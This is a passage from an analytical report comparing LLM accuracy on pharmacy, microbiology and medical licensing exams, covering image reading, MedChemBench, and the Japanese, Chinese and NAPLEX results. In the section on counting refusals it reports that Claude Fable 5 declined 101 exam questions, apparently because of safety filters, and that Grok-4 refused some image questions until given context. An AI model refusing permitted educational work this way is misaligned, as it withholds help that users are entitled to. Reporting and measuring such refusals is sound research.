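Here *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly, *H* is 1 for a higher-order question and 0 for a recall question, *L* is the question's length, *I* is 1 if there is an image and 0 if not, and *D* is the share of students who got the question wrong. The coefficient *b*₁ measures the difference between higher-order and recall questions that are alike in the other three respects. If it is close to zero, those three features account for the drop in accuracy, but if it is clearly negative, something else about higher-order questions is hard for the model. For instance, a value of −0.69 halves the odds of a correct answer, which lowers an accuracy of 95% to about 90%.

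Including *D* changes what *b*₁ means. Questions are hard for students partly because they require reasoning, so adjusting for difficulty removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. With *D* in the equation, *b*₁ shows whether higher-order questions are harder for the model than the students' results would predict. It makes sense to report the results both with and without *D*.

The 227 questions are probably too few to estimate four coefficients. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per coefficient, so the top model's 20 errors would support only two. Combining the five models' answers would not help much, since the models probably share many of their errors.

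A more direct test would be to ask the model for each fact separately and then give it the case. If it misses the fact that vancomycin can harm the kidneys and then chooses vancomycin for the man on the ventilator, the choice shows a gap in its knowledge. If it gets all four facts right and still chooses vancomycin, it has failed to apply them to the patient.

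## Images, chemical structures and clinical microbiology

A model has to interpret the picture in a question before it can answer, so a wrong answer can come from a misread picture as well as from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Yesil reports lower scores on images, medicinal chemistry and clinical microbiology, but does not report which of these failures caused them.

### How a model takes in a picture

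A vision-language model is an LLM that accepts images as well as text. Companies don't publish every detail of their models, but in the usual design, software first resizes the picture and cuts it into a grid of square patches, each perhaps 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.

At this point a patch is a list of numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The model multiplies this list by a table of numbers learned in training. The result is a vector, a new list of numbers that represents the patch's content, and the model adds information about the patch's position in the grid. The image encoder, a separate part of the model, then updates each vector using the others. This way, the vector for a patch with a short slanted line can come to represent one side of a six-sided ring.

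A final step converts the patch vectors into the same format as the vectors for pieces of text. The language model processes both in one sequence, so it can use both the picture and the question to produce an answer.

Resizing an image can erase small details. Suppose software shrinks a screenshot of an exam page from 2,000 pixels wide to 500. An NH₂ label on a drawn molecule goes from 24 pixels high to 6, and the two lines of a double bond go from 8 pixels apart to 2, so the lines may blur into one. Cropping the screenshot to the drawing before uploading it avoids most of this loss.

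The encoder can lose details too. Many encoders learn from pictures paired with captions, and a caption like "chemical structure of an antibiotic" fits thousands of drawings. Training on such pairs does little to make the encoder preserve two letters in a drawn molecule, even though they can decide the answer.

### A question about cephalexin

A hypothetical exam question might show a drawing of the antibiotic cephalexin, without its name, and ask which of four penicillins has the same side chain. Cephalexin is a cephalosporin, a class of drugs with the same beta-lactam ring as the penicillins but a different second ring next to it. The side chain is the group attached to the beta-lactam ring.

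| Option | Side chain compared with cephalexin's |
|---|---|
| Ampicillin | Identical: a benzene ring and an amino group (NH₂) |
| Amoxicillin | One extra hydroxyl group (OH) on the benzene ring |
| Penicillin G | No amino group |
| Oxacillin | A second, five-atom ring and no amino group |

The answer is ampicillin. Pharmacists need to know this because allergic reactions to these drugs often target the side chain rather than the ring they all share. A patient who is allergic to ampicillin may well react to cephalexin, but cefazolin, a cephalosporin with an unusual side chain, is usually safe.

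A model that overlooks the letters NH₂ in the drawing will probably choose penicillin G. Another might read the drawing perfectly but not know what ampicillin's side chain looks like. A third might describe all the side chains correctly and still choose amoxicillin, perhaps because texts mention it more often. All three get zero marks, although they made different kinds of error.

Two follow-up questions, each asked in a new chat, can distinguish these failures. The first uses the drug's name instead of the drawing, such as "Which penicillin has the same side chain as cephalexin?" A model that answers this correctly but failed the original question probably misread the drawing. The second question describes all the side chains in words and asks for the match. A model that fails this question has a problem with reasoning. If it answers correctly here but fails the question with the name, it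 lacks the chemical knowledge.

A right answer to the original question is harder to interpret. Cephalexin's structure appears in many textbooks and websites, so a model may recognise the whole drawing without identifying the side chain. Adding one hydroxyl group would test this, because the drawing would then show cefadroxil, another cephalosporin, and the right answer would be amoxicillin.

### How exact the reading has to be

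Researchers test the reading step on its own by asking a model to turn a drawing into SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Benzene, for example, is c1ccccc1. *MolSight* (2026), a paper on a vision-language model built for chemistry, points out that an exact match requires every atom symbol, bond and ring to be right. It also requires the right stereochemistry, the arrangement of the atoms in space, which drawings show with solid and dashed wedges.

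Small error rates add up quickly under this standard. Cephalexin has 24 non-hydrogen atoms and 26 bonds between them. If a model reads each of these 50 items correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole molecule right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). It would get the side chain alone, which has ten atoms and ten bonds, right about 82% of the time.

*MolSight* also measures partial success with Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small fragments shared by the true molecule and the model's version, divided by the number that occur in either. A version with one extra hydroxyl group would still score fairly high but would lead to the wrong answer in the cephalexin question. Exact accuracy on the relevant part of the molecule is therefore the better measure for exam questions like that one.

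General-purpose models did badly on all the measures in *MolSight*. The specialised model did much better from the same drawings, so the drawings contain enough information. The researchers attribute the gap to the way general-purpose models represent images. In *ReactBench*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with diagrams of chemical reactions. GPT-4o located elements well in ordinary diagrams but made errors in diagrams containing molecules and reaction pathways.

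### Gram stains and susceptibility tables

Clinical microbiology uses images of Gram stains, which turn one large group of bacteria purple and another pink. Purple spheres in clusters suggest staphylococci, and those in chains suggest streptococci. A model can misread the image by mistaking clusters for chains. It can also recognize the clusters but fail to link them to staphylococci, or identify staphylococci and then choose a drug that the patient shouldn't have.

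A photograph is easier to misread than a typed table. The colours depend on the lighting and on how long the technician rinsed the slide, and each bacterium may cover only a few pixels.

A susceptibility table lists the drugs that the laboratory tested against a patient's microbe. For each drug it gives the lowest concentration that stopped growth, known as the MIC, and often a verdict such as susceptible or resistant. If the table is a picture, the model may take a number from the wrong row. MICs of different drugs are also not comparable, because each drug has its own cut-off. Under US cut-offs, *E. coli* with a ciprofloxacin MIC of 0.5 mg/L is not susceptible to ciprofloxacin, but *E. coli* with a ceftriaxone MIC of 1 mg/L is susceptible to ceftriaxone. A model that picks the drug with the lowest MIC would therefore choose ciprofloxacin, the worse option. A model that reads the verdicts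 correctly can still choose a drug that doesn't reach the infected organ.

### The same questions with and without images

In *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from seeing the images in exam questions. They used 800 questions from four years of the Japanese licensing exam for clinical laboratory technicians, who carry out tests like the Gram stain. Of these questions, 130 had images, and the researchers gave those to six models twice, once with the image and once with only the text. Each question had five options, sometimes with more than one right answer. To score, a model had to pick all the right ones, and it had to reply with numbers only. The researchers repeated everything three times and averaged the results.

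The column for text questions in this table follows from the overall scores and the image scores.

| | Text questions | Image questions, image withheld | Image questions, image supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 52.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 49.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 46.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.0% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 24.1% | 42.6% |
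| Neva-22B | 32.4% | 30.8% | 15.1% |

GPT-5 got half of the image questions right without seeing the images, compared with the 20% or less that guessing would give. The text of many of these questions is evidently enough to work out the answer, or at least to rule out some options. A model that reads images badly can therefore still get a decent score on image questions.

The gain from the image is more informative, but it should be compared with the number of errors each model made without the image. GPT-4o-mini gained 18 points and GPT-4o only 11, but GPT-4o had fewer errors to fix. Adding the image cut errors by 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for GPT-4o, so the two used it about equally well. It cut GPT-5's errors by 71%. Nvidia's Neva-22B did worse with images than without. Murakami and colleagues report that it often gave blank or badly formatted answers.

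Scores also varied with the kind of image. GPT-5 scored 97% on schematic diagrams, 85% on photographs (which included tissue under the microscope and laboratory instruments) and 83% on graphs. GPT-4o-mini scored 48% on photographs but only 24% on graphs. There were only 91 questions with photographs, 21 with graphs and 12 with diagrams, so only the large differences between models mean much. Chemical structures had no category of their own. Diagrams are probably the closest, since both consist of clean lines and labels.

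The pharmacy study's "ChatGPT-4o-mini" is probably GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 56.0% on the whole Japanese exam, below the pass mark of 60%. The Japanese exam's language, strict scoring and ban on written reasoning may explain part of the gap between that score and the 91.2% in the pharmacy study. If the model did as badly on the pharmacy images as on the Japanese ones, at most 34 of the 227 questions could have included images, given its 20 errors there. The gap also makes it a little more plausible that the pharmacy study tested o4-mini instead.

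### Microbiology in the technician exam

In clinical microbiology, GPT-5 scored about 95% with or without the images. This is close to its overall score of 93.9%, so microbiology was not a weak point for it. GPT-4o generally scored between 70% and 80% across subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored lower.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models read Gram stains. Of the 130 image questions, 110 were in five subjects, including physiology and haematology, and only 20 were in microbiology and four other subjects combined. The microbiology questions mostly tested knowledge through text. All six models did worse in the five subjects with many images than in the others, and the drop was much larger for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-5.

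Yesil's claim about microbiology could still be right for the models in the pharmacy study, which may have been weaker than GPT-5. The exams also differ, since a laboratory technician's exam is more likely to ask how to grow or identify a bacterium, while a pharmacy exam is more likely to ask which drug to give once the lab report arrives.

### Images in a medical exam

Liu and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 793 Japanese medical exam questions, 203 of them with images, and found a much smaller gap between text and image questions.

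| | Text questions | Image questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 96.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 93.6% | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.3% | 92.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok-4 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 6.0 |

The gap was statistically significant for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95% interval for Gemini's gap runs from about one point in favour of image questions to about five points against them, so the gap could still be as large as GPT-5's. Gemini answered 195 image questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 190. Only Gemini and Grok-4 differed significantly from each other on those questions (p = 0.04), and that difference would not be significant after a correction for six comparisons.

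A doctor and a medical student reviewed the wrong answers. The models often misdiagnosed X-ray and CT images, mainly because they confused left and right. Such images normally show the patient's left side on the right, as if the doctor were facing the patient. The final answer looks the same whether a model doesn't know this convention or misreads which side of the picture is which. Grok-4 also refused to answer six questions with pictures of faces or genitals until the researchers explained that the questions came from a medical licensing exam.

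Both Japanese studies tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their scores on text questions were within three points of each other across the two exams, but on image questions Gemini scored 79% in the technician exam and 96% in the medical exam, while GPT-5 scored 86% and 94%. The technician exam may simply have harder images. Liu and colleagues also switched on the models' reasoning modes, let them explain their answers, and used a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single image score for a model is therefore of little use without details of the exam and the settings.

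### MedChemBench

More recent evidence on chemical structures comes from MedChemBench, a test OpenAI introduced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* on 20 November 2026. Its 99 problems concern early drug research and are much harder than pharmacy exam questions. A detailed Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), describes how the test works.

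OpenAI took the problems from 117 papers and patents with 761 different molecular structures. Each problem is set at a certain point in a real research project. The model receives the researchers' goal, the compounds they had studied by then and some of their results. It must then explain the evidence, build a molecule, predict a property or choose the next compound. OpenAI scores the answer against what the researchers later found.

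One problem is about drugs that block PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers study. The model has to predict how three similar compounds will behave. In the real experiments, compound 23 blocked the protein at a lower concentration, but compound 24 passed through cell membranes more easily and liver enzymes broke it down more slowly. Improving one property often worsens another, so choosing a compound is hard even for someone who reads every structure correctly.

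GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest top model, earned 84.5% of the available credit. The scores for the separate parts are for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which earned 83.3% overall. Some press reports, including *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026), don't clearly distinguish between the two models' results.

| Part of the answer | Average share of the credit | GPT-6 Astra's score |
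|---|---|---|
| Molecular structures | 37.5% | 95.4% |
| Scientific explanation | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Ranking and choosing compounds | 17.5% | 50.4% |
| Predicting numbers | 8.9% | 47.0% |

The overall score is high largely because structures and explanations account for almost three quarters of the credit. If the four parts counted equally, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 71%. On numbers, a prediction of twice or half the true value gets half the credit, so a model would score roughly 47% if every prediction were off by a factor of two.

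OpenAI tested eleven of its own models, with ten answers per problem at each setting. The models differed most in handling chemical structures. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model of the previous generation, got 47.3% of the credit for structures, and GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model overall, got 12.4%. In one problem, the models had to attach two pieces to a central structure while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten and built a ring of 15 atoms. This is a different molecule, so any properties the model then predicts are for the wrong drug.

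By contrast, all eleven models scored between 43.6% and 52.8% on choosing compounds, and at least one scored higher than GPT-6 Astra. Models that are far better at building molecules are so far only slightly better at choosing which one to pursue.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have seen the original papers in training, which would inflate the scores. Some answers may also lose marks for proposing a workable design that differs from the published one. The test excludes models from other companies, and more than one version has had the same name. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI applications, reported scores from an internal OpenAI test called MedChemBench. GPT-6 Astra got 49.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.4%, a gap of about two points, compared with 25 in November. The questions or the scoring must have changed, so how much the newer model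 improves on the older one depends heavily on the version of the test.

### Which weaknesses remain in current models

Some LLMs can now handle drawn molecules. GPT-6 Astra's 95.4% is strong evidence of this, since its tasks were harder than matching the side chains of two antibiotics. But cheaper or less capable models, including some recent ones, still struggle with them, and a student who uses a chatbot may not know which model is answering. If the pharmacy study's image questions were mostly chemical structures, the low score on them is probably weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

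AI models still had trouble with complex figures in June 2026, when OpenAI published a test of 750 research tasks in biology and medicine. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. OpenAI found that models struggled to extract information from complex figures and long sequence files and to use it in the final answer. The tasks with files may also have been harder in other ways. Giving models the same task with the figure and with a written description of it would show how much of the drop comes from reading the figure.

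The evidence on clinical microbiology is older and varies by question format. GPT-5, from August 2025, already did well on written questions, so newer models are unlikely to have a general gap in their knowledge of microbes. Performance on photographs of stained slides is less certain, because neither Japanese study reports those results separately or includes a model from 2026. Exam pictures are also selected to be clear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces another test in November 2026, notes that everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on published figures may miss.

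The models' clearest remaining weakness is weighing properties against each other, for which even the best earned about half the credit on MedChemBench. These results show that a model can read a molecule almost perfectly, explain the evidence well and still choose the wrong compound. The half-credit scores can't be applied to pharmacy exams, however, because the benchmark is designed for researchers choosing a compound to develop, a very different task from a pharmacist's choice between two approved antibiotics with published guidelines.

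## Other pharmacy and infectious disease exams, and newer models

Whether 90% is a good score depends on how other models do on similar exams. The best comparison comes from Japan, where a small group of researchers has tested successive models on the same pharmacist licensing exam since 2023.

### One Japanese exam, 2023 to 2026

The 107th Japanese National License Examination for Pharmacists took place in February 2022. It had 345 questions in nine subjects, including chemistry, pharmacology, regulations and practice, and 61 of them came with a diagram, such as a graph or a chemical structure. Each question had five options. Some questions had two right answers, and a candidate had to pick both to score. The pass mark was 62.9%, and the candidates who reported their own results averaged 68.2%.

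In *ChatGPT (GPT-4) passed the Japanese National License Examination for Pharmacists in 2022*, Sato and Ogasawara (2024) gave the exam to GPT-4 in November 2023. It passed with 72.5%, but got only 36.1% of the diagram questions right, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Nine months earlier, GPT-3.5, which couldn't take images, had scored 43.5% on the questions without diagrams.

Sato and colleagues then compared 18 models available in 2024, and 13 reached the pass mark. Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service, came first with 87.2%, two questions ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The top models of the four services in the study still did poorly in chemistry, averaging 51%, compared with 96% in pharmacology.

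In June 2026 the same researchers tested four newer models, and three of them got nearly every question right. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), by Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai, reports that GPT-5.5 missed three questions, so it got at least 58 of the 61 diagram questions right and at least 16 of the 19 with chemical structures. No model in the 2024 comparison got more than 11 of those 19.

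| Tested | Model | Right answers out of 345 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 250 | 72.5% |
| May 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 134 | 38.8% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 294 | 85.2% |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 215 | 62.3% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 299 | 86.7% |
| December 2024 | Perplexity Pro | 301 | 87.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 241 | 69.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 334 | 96.8% |
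| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 339 | 98.3% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 342 | 99.1% |

GPT-3.5 scored 35.4% on the exam in February 2023 and only 38.8% when retested in May 2024, so the rise in the table comes from the newer models. Some of that rise may reflect memorization, since the Japanese health ministry publishes the questions and answers online.

GPT-4o mini, probably the top scorer in the 227-question study, missed the pass mark by two questions. ChatGPT didn't accept images for that model at the time, so all 61 diagram questions counted as wrong. It answered 75.7% of the text questions correctly, and 36 of 40 (90%) in pharmacology. A score of 91.2% is therefore believable for this model on an exam with few diagrams and many questions about what drugs do.

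### How to count refusals

Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, scored lowest of the four models from 2026 because it declined to answer 101 questions. The researchers counted any reply without a final option as a refusal, and every refusal as a wrong answer. Fable 5 got 241 of the other 244 questions right, or 98.8%.

For a student who wants help with every question, 69.9% is the relevant figure, but it almost certainly understates what the model knows. If Fable 5 had answered the other 101 questions and got only 80% of them right, its total would have been about 93%. The 98.8% could be somewhat too high, though, because it leaves out 29% of the exam, and those questions may have been harder.

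Fable 5 declined to answer 18 of the 20 biology questions and 29 of the 40 pharmacology questions, but none of the 95 on pharmacy practice, the subject closest to a pharmacist's daily work. Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai suspect that safety filters meant to block dangerous biological and chemical information caused the refusals, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the filters. If they are right, an infectious disease exam could trigger even more refusals, since so many of its questions are about microbes.

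All four models scored above 62.9%, but a human candidate who left the same questions blank as Fable 5 might still have failed. The exam also requires at least 70% on 90 essential questions, and at least 30% on the essential questions in pharmacology. Fable 5 left 29 pharmacology questions unanswered, so it may have missed the pharmacology minimum.

### The Chinese pharmacist exam

Two studies of the Chinese licensing exam found top scores close to those in the 227-question study. In *Assessing LLMs' Performance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two models in February and March 2025 on 2,306 questions from the 2017 to 2021 exams, leaving out every question with a table or an image. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.0% correctly. The reported score for GPT-4o is 76.1%, or 1,754 correct answers, but the paper's results by year and subject add up to only 1,654, so the real score was probably 71.7%.

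GPT-4o did worst in the basic sciences, where it scored 59.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.1%. It came closest to DeepSeek-R1 in dispensing and prescription review, with 81.7% compared with 90.4%. Questions with several right answers were hard for both models. DeepSeek-R1 answered about 60% of them correctly and GPT-4o 54%.

Huang and colleagues tested five newer models in April 2026 on the 480 questions of the 2024 exam, again without images.

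| Model | All questions | Basic sciences | Drug treatment | Law and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 89.6% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Doubao 2.0 | 89.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.9% | 88.3% | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 72.5% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 65.8% |

The drug treatment column is the most relevant because that subject includes drugs against infections. Overall, the top three models did not differ significantly from one another, but each did significantly better than Qwen and ChatGPT.

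ChatGPT's low score is strange because GPT-5.5 got 99.1% on the Japanese exam two months later, and one version number can hardly explain a 27-point difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was trained on less Chinese pharmacy text, but they can't verify this. Unfamiliarity with Chinese law can't fully explain the score, because ChatGPT did almost as badly in the basic sciences. The researchers also used ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country, and acknowledge that this may have affected which version they got.

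The instructions may also have affected the scores. Huang and colleagues told every model to output only the letter of its answer, so the models couldn't write out their working first. This might also be why the two Chinese studies, taken at face value, show no progress in more than a year. The best score was 90.0% in early 2025 and 89.6% in April 2026, and OpenAI's models went from about 72% to 72.5%. Questions with several right answers don't explain the lack of progress, because they made up about 8% of both tests. Another possible reason is that the exams differed in difficulty from year to year.

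### American practice questions and retrieval

*DrugRAG* tested ten models in 2025 on 141 practice questions for the NAPLEX, the North American licensing exam. The questions describe patients and cover doses, interactions and the choice of treatment. GPT-5 scored highest with 92%, then o3 with 89%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 87% and GPT-4o with 81%. Two small open models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got only 46% each, although one had extra training on biomedical text.

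The test also included o4-mini, the other model that "ChatGPT-4o-mini" could refer to. It scored 76% (95% interval 68% to 82%). So neither of the models that may have ranked first in the 227-question study scored close to 91% on a broad pharmacy exam. The 227 questions were probably easier for LLMs than the NAPLEX practice questions or the Japanese exam.

The study mainly aimed to measure how much retrieval helps. Retrieval means looking up information and giving it to the model before it answers. OpenAI's o3 first reads the question and picks out three to six key medical terms. A service called Medical Chat then uses those terms to find drug information and returns up to 200 words on topics such as uses, dose limits and contraindications. Finally, the model being tested receives the question and this text, with an instruction to base its answer on the text.

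The researchers tried this on the five models that had scored 75% or less.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | below 0.001 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 0.031 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 0.245 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 0.067 |

All five scores rose with retrieval, but the gains were statistically significant only for the three smaller models. With Holm's correction for five tests, Gemma's gain would no longer be significant. Retrieval corrected 35 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's wrong answers but turned 25 right ones into wrong ones, presumably because the extra text was sometimes irrelevant or misleading.

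Part of the gain may come from o3 rather than from the drug information. o3 picked the key terms, which requires understanding the question, and it got 89% of the questions right on its own. The search results given to a small model therefore reflect some of o3's understanding as well as the facts. Medical Chat also uses an LLM to write its summaries. A fairer test of retrieval would let each model choose its own search terms.

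The small models forgot formulas, mixed up units and made arithmetic errors, which looking up drug facts can't fix. Some also confused Tavist with Tavist ND, two products that contain different drugs, and a drug reference could help with that.

The researchers didn't try retrieval on GPT-5 or o3, so the study doesn't show whether it would help them. GPT-5 made about eleven errors on the whole test, so even perfect retrieval could add at most eight points.

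### Exams on infectious disease

Two tests from early 2025 covered infectious disease specifically, with very different results. *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education* (2025) used 160 questions from a 2020 textbook that teaches drug treatment through 20 patient cases. Five chatbots answered them in February and March 2025. The one listed as ChatGPT 3.5 scored highest, at 65.6%, and Google Bard lowest, at 58.8%. Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI fell in between. None of the other four scores differed significantly from ChatGPT's.

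All five scored higher on symptoms (71% to 77%) than on therapy (no more than about 57%). This fits the pattern in the 227-question study, because therapy questions usually require more steps than symptom questions. Some of the textbook's answers may also have been out of date, since treatment guidelines could have changed in the five years after it came out.

"ChatGPT 3.5" may not have been GPT-3.5. GPT-4o mini had already replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, so the researchers may well have tested GPT-4o mini without knowing it. In that case, GPT-4o mini scored 65.6% on these cases and, if the name in Yesil's post is right, 91.2% on the pharmacy exam questions.

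At Miguel Hernández University in Spain, five models took the final exams of four medical courses in January and February 2025. Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *When AI models take the exam*, compared the results with those of the students on the same courses. The exams were in Spanish, with four options per question and a penalty for wrong answers. For infectious diseases the mark out of 10 was

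10 × (right answers − 0.25 × wrong answers) / number of questions

so a mark of 9 does not mean 90% right. The models answered every question, which makes it possible to convert their marks. If *p* is the share of right answers, the mark is 10 × (1.25*p* − 0.25).

| Model | Mark out of 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.88 | 99% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 9.75 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 9.63 | 97% |
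| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.13 | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.75 | 90% |

The students averaged 4.28, and the best student got 7.85. Students could leave questions blank without a penalty, so their average mark implies only that they got between 43% and 54% of the questions right on average.

The lowest-scoring model on this exam got 90%, which was still far better than the students did. No two models differed significantly, even though o1 scored nine points higher than Gemini. The scores are consistent with an exam of about 50 questions, where nine points is only four or five questions.

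Students scored lowest in infectious diseases, the course in which the models scored highest. Students averaged higher in respiratory medicine, at 5.78, but GPT-4o's mark of 7.46 there converts to only 80%. A course that is hard for students may be easy for a model, perhaps because it involves a lot of memorising.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table shows the highest and lowest scores in each of the most recent tests.

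| Exam | Questions | Tested | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese pharmacist exam | 345 | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, 99.1% | Claude Fable 5, 69.9% |
| Chinese pharmacist exam of 2024 | 480 | April 2026 | Kimi 2.6, 89.6% | ChatGPT 5.4, 72.5% |
| NAPLEX practice questions | 141 | 2025 | GPT-5, 92% | Two 8-billion-parameter models, 46% |
| Chinese pharmacist exams of 2017–2021 | 2,306 | February–March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 90.0% | GPT-4o, about 72% |
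| Infectious disease textbook cases | 160 | February–March 2025 | ChatGPT 3.5, 65.6% | Google Bard, 58.8% |
| Spanish infectious diseases course | About 50 | January–February 2025 | OpenAI o1, 99% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 90% |

These scores are not a reliable ranking of the models. Microsoft Copilot got 60.9% on the textbook cases and 98% on the Spanish exam within about two months. Copilot may have changed a little in that time, but most of the difference must come from the questions and the way the researchers asked them.

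Question sets for the same exam can also differ. *DrugRAG* cites three earlier tests of GPT-4 on NAPLEX practice questions, with scores of 78.8%, 87% and 87.1%. An eight-point gap between two models tested on different sets may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

The language of an exam affects the score, at least for older models. Sato and Ogasawara list three exams that other researchers gave to an early ChatGPT in two languages. On the Taiwanese pharmacist exam, it scored 54.5% in Chinese and 63.5% in English. The gap was about three points on a Japanese medical exam and 22 points on an Israeli exam in obstetrics and gynaecology. The gap is probably smaller for newer models, but none of these tests measured that.

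Leaving out questions with images raises scores. GPT-4 scored 72.5% on the full Japanese exam and 80.0% on the questions without diagrams. Both Chinese tests left images out, whereas the five models in the 227-question study were given at least some. GPT-4 also did better when a question had only one right answer. Among the Japanese questions without diagrams, it scored 87.7% on those with one right answer and 72.5% on those that could have more than one.

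Copilot, Perplexity and ChatGPT are products, and companies can change the models inside them at any time. Perplexity also searches the web, so its 87.2% on an exam with published answers may not be comparable with the score of a model without web search. Searching can't have mattered much in the 2024 comparison, because o1 was only two questions behind.

### How fast the scores have risen

The Japanese series avoids most of these problems because its questions, language and answer key stayed the same. When scores are this high, error counts show the pace of improvement better than accuracy. GPT-4 made 95 errors in November 2023, the best model in the 2024 comparison made 44, and GPT-5.5 made three. Errors roughly halved in thirteen months, then fell by more than 90% in the next eighteen.

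The exact pace of improvement is uncertain because newer models had more chances to see the published answers in training, and each took the exam only once. Another researcher gave GPT-4 the same questions without diagrams, and it scored 78.2%, about two points lower than Sato and Ogasawara found. That difference is small compared with the rise from 72.5% to 99.1%, but larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

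The four 2025 models that Liu and colleagues tested also scored near the maximum on the Japanese medical exam, each getting more than 95% overall.

By these standards, an average of 90% on pharmacy questions was a strong result at the end of 2024, when no model in the Japanese comparison reached it. By late 2025 it was ordinary for a leading model. For the best models of 2026 it would be low, unless the questions were unusually hard, the instructions hurt performance or the model refused to answer. For GPT-4o mini, 91.2% is high at any date, and well above its score on the Japanese exam even without the diagrams.

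OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.5 missed only three questions on the 107th exam, so that exam can hardly show whether the newer models are better at pharmacy.

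## What an exam score says about a model's competence

A student who missed only three questions on the Japanese pharmacist exam, as GPT-5.5 did, would almost certainly know a lot about pharmacy. Whether the same score means the same thing for a model is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score measures the ability people take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that, unlike a person's height, this ability (the "construct") can't be measured directly.

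Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity). The questions should cover all of the ability (content validity), and scores should predict how people do later in real settings (predictive validity). Scores should also agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different ones (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for LLMs and found that only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. In medicine, *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) checked popular exam-based tests against real clinical data and found significant gaps.

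### From students to models

It is tempting to argue like this:

1. A student who scores 90% on an infectious disease exam is competent in infectious disease.
2. The model scored 90% on the exam.
3. So the model is competent in infectious disease.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about students and the model isn't a student. The argument would need a broader premise, that anyone or anything that scores 90% is competent, but the evidence for that premise comes from people.

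Even for students, whether a score of 90% indicates competence depends on how they reached it. A PharmD student who knows which drugs treat MRSA pneumonia has usually also worked under supervision in pharmacies and hospitals, talked to patients, and had a pharmacist correct her mistakes. A written exam tests little of this, but students tend to gain the knowledge and the practical skill together, so the score is a sign of both. A model can acquire the knowledge from text without any of the practice.

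*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the skills that clinical work requires beyond exam knowledge, such as taking a patient's history, communicating uncertainty and making decisions with incomplete information. A pharmacist also has to recognise when to stop and call the doctor.

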